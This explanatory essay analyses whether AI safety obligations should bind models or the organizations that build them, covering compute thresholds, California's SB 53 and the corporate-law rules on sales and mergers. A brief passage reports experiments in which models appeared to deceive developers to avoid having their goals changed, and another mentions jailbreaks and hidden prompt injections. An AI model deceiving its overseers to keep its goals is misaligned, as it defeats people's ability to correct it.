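# Attaching AI safety obligations to models rather than to the organizations that build them

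## What it means for a safety duty to follow a model

An AI safety obligation is a requirement to take or avoid certain actions because of the dangers of an AI model, such as to test the model before release, guard it against theft, report accidents, or keep certain parties from obtaining it. Some of these obligations are law, and others are promises that a developer makes in a safety framework, its published policy on how it will test, secure and limit its most capable models. There are two broad ways to decide whom an obligation binds. An organization-based duty (called "entity-based" in the literature) applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics, such as heavy spending on AI research. A model-based duty applies because of what a model is or descends from, and it binds anyone who has a specified relation to that model, such as holding a copy.

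Whether a safety duty attaches to a model or to the organization that built it hardly matters while one company trains the model, keeps it on its own machines and sells access to it. The choice begins to matter when someone moves or changes the model, which is easy because a model is a set of computer files.

### Models, copies and descendants

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that definitions often blur the line between a model and the product around it. They propose defining a model as the trained weights plus the architecture, which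 specifies exactly how the weights turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface, the configuration and any other components. On this definition, the filters that block dangerous answers and the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation belong to the system, so someone who obtains only the weights gets the model without those protections.

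Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights to themselves or to chosen hosts. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, even when the dataset is harmless and commonly used and no one intends that effect. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and produces an adapter, a set of extra trained numbers that attaches to them. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, since it does nothing without the original weights.

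Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without copying any weights. A developer puts questions to the first model, collects its answers and trains the second model on them.

A model, its copies and the models derived from it form a lineage, and each model made from another is a derivative. If each derivative is fine-tuned from one parent, the lineage can be drawn as a family tree with the original model at the root. Lineages can be large. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of one open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Some of these were made by merging, which averages the weights of several parent models, so they do not fit on a tree. Outsiders also cannot rely on labels to trace a lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms such as Hugging Face, the largest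 public store of models, let uploaders name the model they started from, but the entry is optional and nobody verifies it.

A model lineage involves people in four roles. The developer trains a model, the modifier changes it, the host stores its weights or serves them to others, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. One firm often fills several of these roles. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the European rules, a modifier typically specializes a model for one sector or function and then builds it into its own system, which makes the modifier a deployer too. Modifiers far outnumber developers. Williams and colleagues, who call them "downstream developers", put their number in the thousands, ranging from individuals to multinational corporations. Their term also covers people who only write software around a model. Under the narrow definition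 of a model, those people have changed a system but not the model, so a duty that followed the weights would apply to them as deployers.

### Trigger, addressee and end

A safety duty that follows a model falls on a person because of that person's relation to the model, such as having trained it, holding it, modifying it or serving it. The law has to specify that relation, because a model cannot test itself, answer a regulator or pay a fine, and a statute that imposed duties on the model itself would bind nobody. Sun and colleagues ask for this precision in any regulation that relies on the word "model". They say it should be clear what the law regulates, which actor is responsible and which modifications trigger obligations, and that each obligation should fall on an identifiable entity.

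People arguing over the two designs tend to merge three decisions that a drafter can make separately. One is what triggers the duty. Thresholds of computing power, revenue or spending are common in regulation, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The computation used to train a model is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have based its trigger on the model, applying to those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording for a trigger based on the developer, which would come under the law if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

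The addressee is the person who must perform the duty once it is triggered, and the trigger does not determine who that is. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted, has a model-based trigger, but it binds entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A company that buys such a model has not trained it, so on that wording alone the purchase does not make the company an addressee. For a duty to follow a model, it needs both a model-based trigger and an addressee defined by a relation to the model that newcomers can enter, such as holding or hosting the weights.

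Other combinations are possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who generally favor rules for organizations, describe a hybrid in which a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP takes on duties across the whole company, including its internal governance and its defenses against disloyal staff. A fact about one model would then trigger duties that need not concern that model. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of workshops on regulating the most advanced AI, discuss a public registry and suggest that registration could be a condition for legally using, selling or buying a model, which would bind buyers as well as sellers. Different triggers could also apply to the same party. Williams and colleagues list several candidates for duties on modifiers: the modifier's number of employees, the computation spent on the modification, the computation behind the original model, and whether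 the original developer's safety argument still holds for the changed version.

Drafters must also decide what ends a duty, and they often do so through the wording of its trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test is based on last year's spending and this year's plans, so a company can leave its scope by cutting its budget. The trigger "trained or initiated the training" refers to a past event, so it remains met after the model is sold or deleted. A duty on whoever holds the weights ends for that holder when they no longer have a copy. A duty can also lapse because newer models are more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests, so a model can leave the category without any change to its weights. Toner and Fist compared this sort of moving definition with a fixed threshold of riskiness,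 which would continue to cover models far behind the state of the art, and thought the moving definition more feasible. Under a moving definition, however, a duty meant to follow a model through years of resale and modification may lapse before a late buyer acquires the model.

### Prohibitions and positive duties

Who can sensibly owe a duty also depends on what it requires. A student with a laptop can obey a prohibition, such as a ban on transferring the weights, as well as a large corporation can, but a positive duty requires work. Williams and colleagues draw roughly this distinction for modifiers, between avoiding "risk-producing" activities, such as fine-tuning a model on data about chemical or biological weapons, and undertaking "risk-reducing" ones, including testing, documentation, safeguards and incident reports.

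A safety duty that follows a model can easily fall to someone without the skill, money or access to carry it out. A customer may fine-tune a closed-weight model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's machines. That customer never holds the weights, so cannot guard them, and may know little about how the developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues think a modifier who does have the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of a change, though the original developer has less control over what such a modifier does. If many more firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), there might not be enough experts to write them or enough regulators to read them closely. Compliance costs also tend to burden small firms most.

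Drafters can scale a safety duty to suit whoever holds it. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone who modifies a model would show that it stays within the bounds of the original developer's safety case, instead of testing it from scratch, and would add to the existing documentation rather than write their own. This only helps if the original developer shares the documents, so a lighter duty on the modifier may depend on the developer having a duty to share them.

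Prohibitions are easier to pass on, but to obey a ban on transferring a model and its derivatives, a person must still know that their file is one of them. If labels are optional and unverified, someone could download a mislabeled derivative, send it to a colleague and unknowingly break the ban.

### Company A and Model M

Suppose Company A trains Model M with 3×10^26 FLOP. In its safety framework, the company promises to test M for dangerous abilities, secure the weights against theft and report incidents. (SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework for their frontier models, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters.) All three promises are positive duties, and as promises they bind only Company A, because nobody else has made them.

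Suppose a legislature turns the promises into law in one of two pure forms. Under the organization-based law, every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, as Company A does, must test, secure and report on the models it trains, stores or deploys. Under the model-based law, everyone who holds, modifies, hosts or deploys M or a derivative of M, whatever their size, must do the same for their version for as long as they do so. Six things then happen to M.

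*M moves to a sister company.* Company A transfers the weights to another subsidiary of its parent and keeps no copy. If the sister company spends less than $1 billion, the organization-based law does not apply to it, and Company A has no further duties for M, though it keeps its duties for its other models. The result changes if the law treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking regulation does this. The model-based law applies to the sister company from the day it receives the weights, regardless of who owns it.

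If Company A sells M, whether the buyer owes the duties under the organization-based law depends on the buyer's own budget. A large AI developer already owes them and must now test and secure M too. A shipping firm with no research program owes none of them. Under the model-based law, either buyer owes all three, and Company A no longer owes them once it has deleted its last copy.

*Company A places M with a cloud host.* Company A still deploys M and still spends its billion, so its organization-based duty continues unchanged. Under the same law, the host owes a duty for M only if its own research spending passes the threshold. The model-based law places duties on both companies, and it covers the host because the host stores M and runs it for others. Someone must then divide the work between them, because the host controls the servers while Company A knows how it trained M and what to test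 for. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use compute thresholds and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference, which means running a finished model.

*A customer fine-tunes M with 5×10^25 FLOP.* That is one sixth of the compute used to train M, a large amount for fine-tuning. Under the organization-based law, a customer below the spending line has no duties. Company A is responsible for the new version only if it stores or serves it, as it would if the customer had fine-tuned M through Company A's API. Under the model-based law, the new version is a derivative, and the customer has the three duties for it. A real statute may set a minimum size of change. In the European Union, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For M, that would be 10^26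 FLOP.

*A rival distills M.* The rival sends M many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Under the organization-based law, the rival must test and secure the new model only if the rival is over the threshold, regardless of how it trained the model. Under the model-based law, the result depends on whether the definition of a derivative includes distillation. If it does, the rival owes the duties even though its model contains none of M's weights. Otherwise, the new model counts as the start of a separate lineage, and M's duties don't extend to it. Company A's obligations for M stay the same in either case.

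*Company A publishes M as open weights.* Under the organization-based law, Company A remains bound for M and its other models as long as it keeps spending and continues to store or deploy M. Those who download M have no duties unless they are large enough to be covered themselves. Under the model-based law, anyone who downloads M becomes bound, regardless of size, and so does every site that offers a copy. They must all test M, report incidents and secure the weights, even though the weights are publicly available. Their duties end only when they delete their copy and stop using the model.

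## The case for regulating the organization

In a July 2025 paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for placing duties on organizations. Their proposal focuses on the companies that build the most advanced AI, of which they count five to ten in the United States. The law would address all of a company's risky activities together, including those unrelated to any particular model. They leave open what the law should require. Covered companies could face a modest disclosure duty or oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suspect they would disagree with each other about which is right.

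They also reject rules aimed at the uses of AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. They add that users can seldom detect a danger that arose in training. This is also an argument against a model-based duty that requires small deployers to run safety tests. It is a much weaker argument against a ban on passing the weights to someone else, because complying with that ban requires no testing.

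### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Most model-based laws use training compute as their trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research singles out models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such proxies, which are common in law, but argue that this one is getting worse.

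Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. These models also do better with more compute for each answer, so the same weights can become more capable after training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the same shift as a threat to any rule that relies on the scale of pretraining, the long initial run on general data.

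A fixed threshold can also capture too many models. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that Grok 3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. She cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Yet a developer can stay below the threshold by distilling or compressing an already capable model.

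Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds simple and clean but imprecise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* attributes the weakness to using compute as a proxy for ability and ability as a proxy for risk. It also gives the main advantage, which is that developers can estimate compute before training starts and so know early whether the law will apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that advised the state, concludes that compute may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter for deciding who deserves a closer look. Further scrutiny will clear harmless models that the filter flags, but a model such as o1-mini would pass through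 without anyone examining it.

Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, should all the compute used to run it count as training? If a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, does a new model with that design also count as above the threshold? They think each question has many possible answers, that companies would favor the answers that kept them below the threshold, and that regulators would have to spend time auditing the calculations.

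Some of these questions have workable answers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computation, discarded branches of training, and the compute behind any "teacher" model used for distillation. It would accept reasonable estimates. It warns that leaving out discarded work would let developers hide much of their development process. Continual learning is harder to deal with because it blurs the line between training a model and running it.

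Ball and Ramakrishnan also feared that American states would adopt conflicting definitions. So far the wording has converged. According to Maldonado, New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to match California's language, and an Illinois statute and a draft federal bill use the same definition. States could still count compute differently under the same wording, which was part of the original worry.

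All these objections concern using compute to find dangerous models, and they matter much less once a regulator has identified one. Suppose a regulator tests Model M, finds that it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and names M in an order that binds everyone who holds it. Nobody then needs to know how much compute went into M, and the regulator could name a model like o1-mini just as easily. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the European Commission can already classify a model as posing systemic risk after considering its benchmark results, number of users and other evidence, even if the model is below the EU's compute threshold. The resulting duties fall on the model's provider, so this is a precedent for naming a model but not for binding later holders.

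The point about thinking time does apply to a named model, M. If M becomes more capable as its holder spends more on computing for each answer, a test with a small budget will understate what a wealthy holder could do with M. The regulator would have to test M with as much computing power as a likely holder could afford.

### Dangerous abilities and the incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan see several problems with a law that avoids proxies and applies to any model with a stated dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive people in harmful ways. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. In some experiments, models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but it is unclear whether models would do this outside the laboratory. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when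 they are hardest to assess. A law that applies only once a danger is clear also can't help the public learn about dangers before they are obvious, which is one purpose of regulation.

The most practical objection from advocates of regulating the organization concerns incentives. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one, or not to disclose what it finds. That is a serious problem while the public depends on developers for most of its knowledge about these systems.

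Earlier drafting attempts show some of the difficulty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of models partly by ability, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological weapons. But according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order's reporting duties relied on a compute threshold until the Department of Commerce could write more detailed technical conditions. An early version of SB 1047 covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The final version dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

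Maldonado shares many of the criticisms of compute but draws a different conclusion. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. A specialist body could revise its tests faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Developers would still have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, though, unless someone else also ran the tests.

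Naming models individually reduces the problem of definition, because the regulator only has to judge one model, M, on the available evidence and doesn't need a formula that will sort every future model correctly. But Company A may still test less thoroughly, because it knows a bad result could impose permanent duties on M and lower its resale value. The law can counter this by requiring the tests regardless of what they might show and by giving outside evaluators access. A duty to test has to bind the developer before anyone knows whether M is dangerous, so it makes sense to attach that duty to the organization.

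Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for part of this in an endnote. They say it might be reasonable, with caution, to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities. Their suggestion does not mention a later buyer of the weights.

### Risks that lie outside any single model

Some dangers don't depend on the properties of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that fails to protect a powerful algorithm, which a foreign adversary steals and uses to train its own models without taking the developer's weights. They also describe a company that fails to vet its staff, one of whom sabotages its internal safety systems, and a second company that secretly abolishes a body meant to prevent such failures. A legislature that tried to regulate dangerous algorithms directly might reveal them by describing them in the statute.

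Other risks come from combinations. A developer could run hundreds of small models, each handling part of a task, that together might be as dangerous as one large model even though each is below the compute threshold. Or a company might have a highly capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could help someone build a weapon. The danger of a model that trades on financial markets also depends partly on the people, software and strategies around it.

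These examples are the strongest part of the argument, because they count against any purely model-based regime, even one that names individual models. An order about M would not protect a training method that Company A keeps in a separate file, and it would not apply to a group of small models that no regulator has named.

Organization-based duties may not be enough on their own. A customer could buy a capable model from one developer and download a weaker one from another, and rules about either developer's internal practices would not apply to the customer who combined them. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that model-based rules should have a smaller role, and do not propose abolishing them.

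An organization-based law also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A law that required a safety report for every new model would have to specify whether a small round of fine-tuning counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a large developer report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. The developer would also report between those intervals before any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever it called that decision. Ball had already warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that continual learning could make the idea of "the model" as a single object obsolete.

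The difficulty of telling versions of a model apart affects some model-based duties more than others. A ban on transferring any version of a model, for example, applies equally to the old version and the new one, so nobody has to distinguish between them, though someone must still distinguish versions of that model from unrelated models.

### Banks, drugs and released weights

American law regulates many financial firms as organizations, with duties that vary by size, whereas it regulates medicines mainly product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to where the risk comes from. A bank provides a continuing service, and a failure anywhere in its operations can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine takes years to develop, and once it has left the factory, the manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous.

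Supporters of regulating the organization think advanced AI resembles banking. A widely used AI system faces constantly changing attacks, including attempts to talk it out of its safeguards and hostile instructions hidden in web pages it reads. Its safety therefore depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

The banking analogy supports organization-based duties while a company controls its model, as when Company A runs its closed-weight model M on its own servers. It offers little support for them once A has sold or published the weights, because better monitoring at A does nothing for copies that other people run. In that respect M resembles a medicine already on the market, but it is harder to control because its new holders can copy it and fine-tune away its safeguards.

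### What a billion-dollar trigger catches and misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is $1 billion in spending on advanced AI research and development, which they define as activity intended to develop or train models on extensive, diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of broad abilities comparable to human cognition. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

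They argue that this trigger would spare startups and focus scarce regulatory expertise on the companies that most need attention. It should also need fewer updates, since the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

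They accept a hybrid in which one model above 10^26 FLOP brings the whole company under the law. The trigger could instead be $100 million of compute spending on a single model, or it could also include a minimum research budget. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI* similarly defends compute thresholds as a temporary way to identify the leading laboratories for testing and disclosure. A hybrid weakens the objection about o1-mini, because once OpenAI had trained any model above the threshold, its duties could extend to everything it built, including o1-mini.

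*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a few weeks before the Carnegie paper, is more skeptical of triggers based on the developer. It distinguishes four kinds of threshold and illustrates each with an existing American or European rule.

| Threshold | Example for AI | Existing rule in another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records |
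| Cost-level | Compute used in training | Certain plants need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra scrutiny |

The working group recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. For laws meant to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, it suggests looking at safety test results. It cautions against general developer-level measures because a small company can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by number of employees, while a large company in another industry could come under the law merely for experimenting with AI. The Institute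 for Law & AI, a legal research group, agreed in comments on a draft that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable to developer-level ones at that time.

Much of this criticism does not apply to the billion-dollar trigger, which counts spending on advanced AI research and ignores employees and total revenue. An insurer that experiments with chatbots would spend far less than that. The DeepSeek example is still a strong objection, because a trigger based on spending will not cover any developer that finds a cheap way to build a powerful model.

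*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also considers when a quantity becomes known, how easily it can be measured and whether outsiders can check it. Research spending is known early because a company sets its budget in advance. It is harder for outsiders to check, because private companies need not publish detailed accounts and a test that depends on the "aim" of research lets them classify projects in their own favor. The report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread noncompliance.

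The largest gap is companies that acquire a model without building one, like the shipping firm in the earlier example. A 40-person firm that buys M and spends $3 million a year on AI falls below the billion-dollar trigger, though it now has the same weights that made Company A worth regulating. Even a company that spent $2 billion on hardware to run M might not be covered, because the sample definition includes developing and training models but doesn't mention running them. A trigger based on all compute spending would cover that company but still miss the small firm.

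Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that organization-based regulation might be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading companies, if models well behind the leaders became able to help many people build biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. Strict controls on possessing and using powerful models are conceivable, but would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

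However, a single sale is enough to open the gap, long before dangerous models are everywhere. If only three companies hold M, a duty on every holder affects just those three and does not require anyone to police the public. The objection from liberty becomes strong when thousands or millions of people have copies.

### How SB 53 decides who is covered

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, works much like one of the hybrids. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

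A "frontier developer" must have trained such a model or begun to train one, and must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Company A qualifies. The 40-person firm does not, because it only bought M. On the plain wording, it would not qualify even if it used another 5×10^25 FLOP to fine-tune M, because its own share of the computing power would still be below the threshold.

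A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Combining their revenue prevents a rich parent company from keeping its AI laboratory in the lower tier by leaving it with no revenue of its own. The definition of a frontier developer has no similar provision for affiliates' compute.

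The text in AGORA sets different duties for the two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only they face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits to address opposition to the bill.

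Thresholds based on revenue and on research spending can cover different companies. An independent laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and sells nothing would exceed the Carnegie paper's $1 billion threshold, but under SB 53 it could at most be an ordinary frontier developer. A company with high revenue that trains one model above 10^26 FLOP for $200 million would be a large frontier developer under SB 53 but fall below the Carnegie paper's threshold.

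SB 53 addresses some risks that don't arise from a model's own properties. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance, internal use of its models, and protection of unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. Algorithmic secrets are not on the list.

The legislature knew the law would leave out some potentially dangerous models. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a review of all three definitions, with recommendations due by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether people can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover them, and whether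 outsiders can verify it. But it must also keep the term "frontier developer" focused on developers that are themselves at the frontier, so it has little reason to propose adding a company that only buys the weights.

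## What happens to safety duties when a model changes hands

SB 53 does not cover a company that only buys a frontier model, so the buyer of Model M takes on Company A's duties only if some other rule transfers them. American law has long had rules for what happens to a company's obligations when its business changes owners, but courts and legislatures developed them mostly for unpaid creditors and injured customers, so they fit safety duties imperfectly. A rule can transfer a liability, meaning a debt for something already done, without transferring a continuing duty. For example, the buyer might have to pay the fine Company A owes for failing to report an accident last year, but not have to report an accident next year.

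In the examples that follow, Company A is a Delaware corporation, like many big American companies, and a large frontier developer under SB 53.

### Sister companies and mergers

If Company A gives M to another subsidiary of its parent, A's duties do not pass to that subsidiary. American law treats each corporation as a separate person, even when several share an owner. The Supreme Court reaffirmed in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that owning a company does not by itself make the owner liable for what that company does. Courts will "pierce the veil" between related companies if the people in control have abused the separation, such as by mixing the companies' money or leaving one of them unable to pay its debts. They are unlikely to do so if the sister company has its own accounts and an ordinary business reason for holding M.

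New York's legislators considered a stronger rule in an early draft of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, which is on the State Senate's website. The draft would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. The legislature dropped the provision before passing the act. Even that provision would have made the sister company pay for violations but would not have required it to test M.

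In a merger, by contrast, Delaware's merger statute makes the surviving company responsible for the debts, liabilities and duties of the company that merged into it, as if the survivor had incurred them itself. If A, the developer that trained M, merges into a shipping firm, the firm owes A's old fines and takes on its continuing duties. A court would probably reject the argument that the shipping firm falls outside SB 53 because it never "trained" M, since accepting it would let a merger erase duties that the merger statute preserves.

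Buyers of large companies often keep the target as a separate company, either by buying its shares or by using a form of merger in which it survives as their subsidiary. The target, Company A, then remains the same legal person and keeps all its obligations, though its new owner can replace the managers and rewrite the safety framework.

### Buying the model without the company

Suppose the 40-person firm from the earlier example pays cash for M and leaves the rest of Company A alone. This is a sale of assets, and the general American rule is that the buyer of a company's assets does not take on the seller's liabilities. The rule lets buyers know what they are paying for, and the seller still has the purchase money with which to pay its creditors. Courts recognize four standard exceptions:

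- The buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication.
- The sale was a merger in all but name (a "de facto merger"). Courts look for signs such as the seller's owners becoming owners of the buyer, the same staff and operations continuing, and the seller dissolving soon afterwards.
- The buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, typically with the same owners or directors and only one company left at the end.
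- The parties used the sale to defraud the seller's creditors.

None of these exceptions applies to the 40-person firm. It paid a fair price, shares no owners with A and made no promise about A's obligations, and A is still in business. They are more useful against a sham, such as a sale of M for a dollar to a new company that A's shareholders control.

California courts recognize a fifth exception, known as the product line exception. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder made by a company that had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer had kept the factory, the designs, the staff and the Alad name, and went on making the same ladders. None of the four exceptions applied, but the California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because the sale had all but destroyed the injured man's remedy against the original maker, the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries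 as the maker had done, and it was fair for a company enjoying the maker's goodwill to bear the burden that came with it. A few other states, including New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington, have adopted versions of the exception, but most have not, and New York's highest court rejected it in 2006.

The product line exception would rarely help with M. Its reasoning depends on the seller having disappeared and the buyer continuing its business, but A still exists and the 40-person firm may want M only for its own use. The exception also concerns strict liability for defective products, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Even if the exception applied, the buyer would have to compensate people harmed by copies of M that A had supplied before the sale, but would not have to test M or guard the weights.

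Federal labor law goes further and can require a buyer to act as well as pay. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed the labor board to order a company that had knowingly bought a business with an unresolved labor violation to reinstate a worker whom the seller had unlawfully fired. An AI regulator could seek a similar rule, but the labor board was remedying a past violation. If the seller of a model had complied with the law until the day of the sale, there would be nothing to remedy.

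### Exclusive licenses and cloud hosts

Under an exclusive license, Company A keeps its ownership of M but promises that only the licensee may use it, perhaps for ten years. A's duties under SB 53 do not pass to the licensee, because A trained M and M is arguably still A's model. The licensee owes only what the contract requires. A can therefore remain responsible for a model on servers it has no right to inspect, unless the contract reserves that right.

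Some licenses come close to being acquisitions. In 2024 Microsoft licensed models from the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff, while Inflection remained a separate company. A court would find it hard to call such a deal a de facto merger, because the start-up survives and its shareholders do not become owners of the licensee in exchange for the start-up's assets.

Placing M with a cloud host changes even less. Under ordinary contract law, someone who delegates a task remains responsible for it unless the person they owe it to agrees otherwise. Company A can pay a host to guard the weights, but this does not end its own duty. The host owes A whatever it promised and may owe other people reasonable care under negligence law, but neither obligation makes it a frontier developer.

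Handing over a model can still trigger a duty for the party that had it. New York's current law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Under that definition, Company A deploys M by licensing or selling it to an unrelated firm, so if M is new, A must publish a transparency report by the time it delivers the weights. One report satisfies this duty, which does not stay attached to M afterward. The statute does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether a sister company counts as one.

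### Sales out of bankruptcy

A failing AI developer's most valuable assets may be its models. If Company A enters bankruptcy, the Bankruptcy Code lets it, or a trustee in its place, sell M with the court's approval after notice and a hearing. The court can order the sale "free and clear" of other people's interests in the property if one of five conditions holds, such as that those people consent or could be compelled to accept money instead. Creditors can then claim against the sale proceeds but not against the buyer. Buyers pay more for an asset without hidden debts, which leaves more for the creditors as a group.

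Courts have read "interests" broadly. When American Airlines bought the assets of Trans World Airlines in 2001, TWA owed travel vouchers to flight attendants under the settlement of a sex discrimination case. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that American took the assets free of the voucher obligation and of pending discrimination claims against TWA. A free-and-clear sale can thus end continuing promises as well as existing debts. If A had promised a customer by contract to monitor M for misuse, the buyer would probably take M free of that promise.

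A bankruptcy court's sale order can shield a buyer from only some claims, as General Motors' bankruptcy showed. The old company sold its main business to a new one in 2009, and in 2014 the new company recalled cars with a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 an appeals court held that the sale order could not block claims by drivers who had received no proper notice of the sale, or claims based on the new company's own conduct. A buyer must also obey the laws that apply to it as the property's new owner, so if a statute required every holder of a model to secure its weights, a buyer at a bankruptcy auction would have to comply.

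Bankruptcy leaves A's accrued fines with A, and its effect on continuing duties depends on how the legislature defined who owes them. Under SB 53, the 40-person firm has the same duties whether it buys M at an auction or in an ordinary sale. The greater danger is that A could lose its duty to follow a safety framework before the auction, while it is still looking for a buyer, because SB 53's upper tier depends on the previous year's revenue and A's sales may have collapsed. A trustee must follow state law when managing the property, but only the law that applies to A at that time.

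### What developers' own frameworks cover

The promises in Company A's voluntary framework do not bind a buyer who has not agreed to them, but the framework's wording could commit the company to sell the model only on certain conditions.

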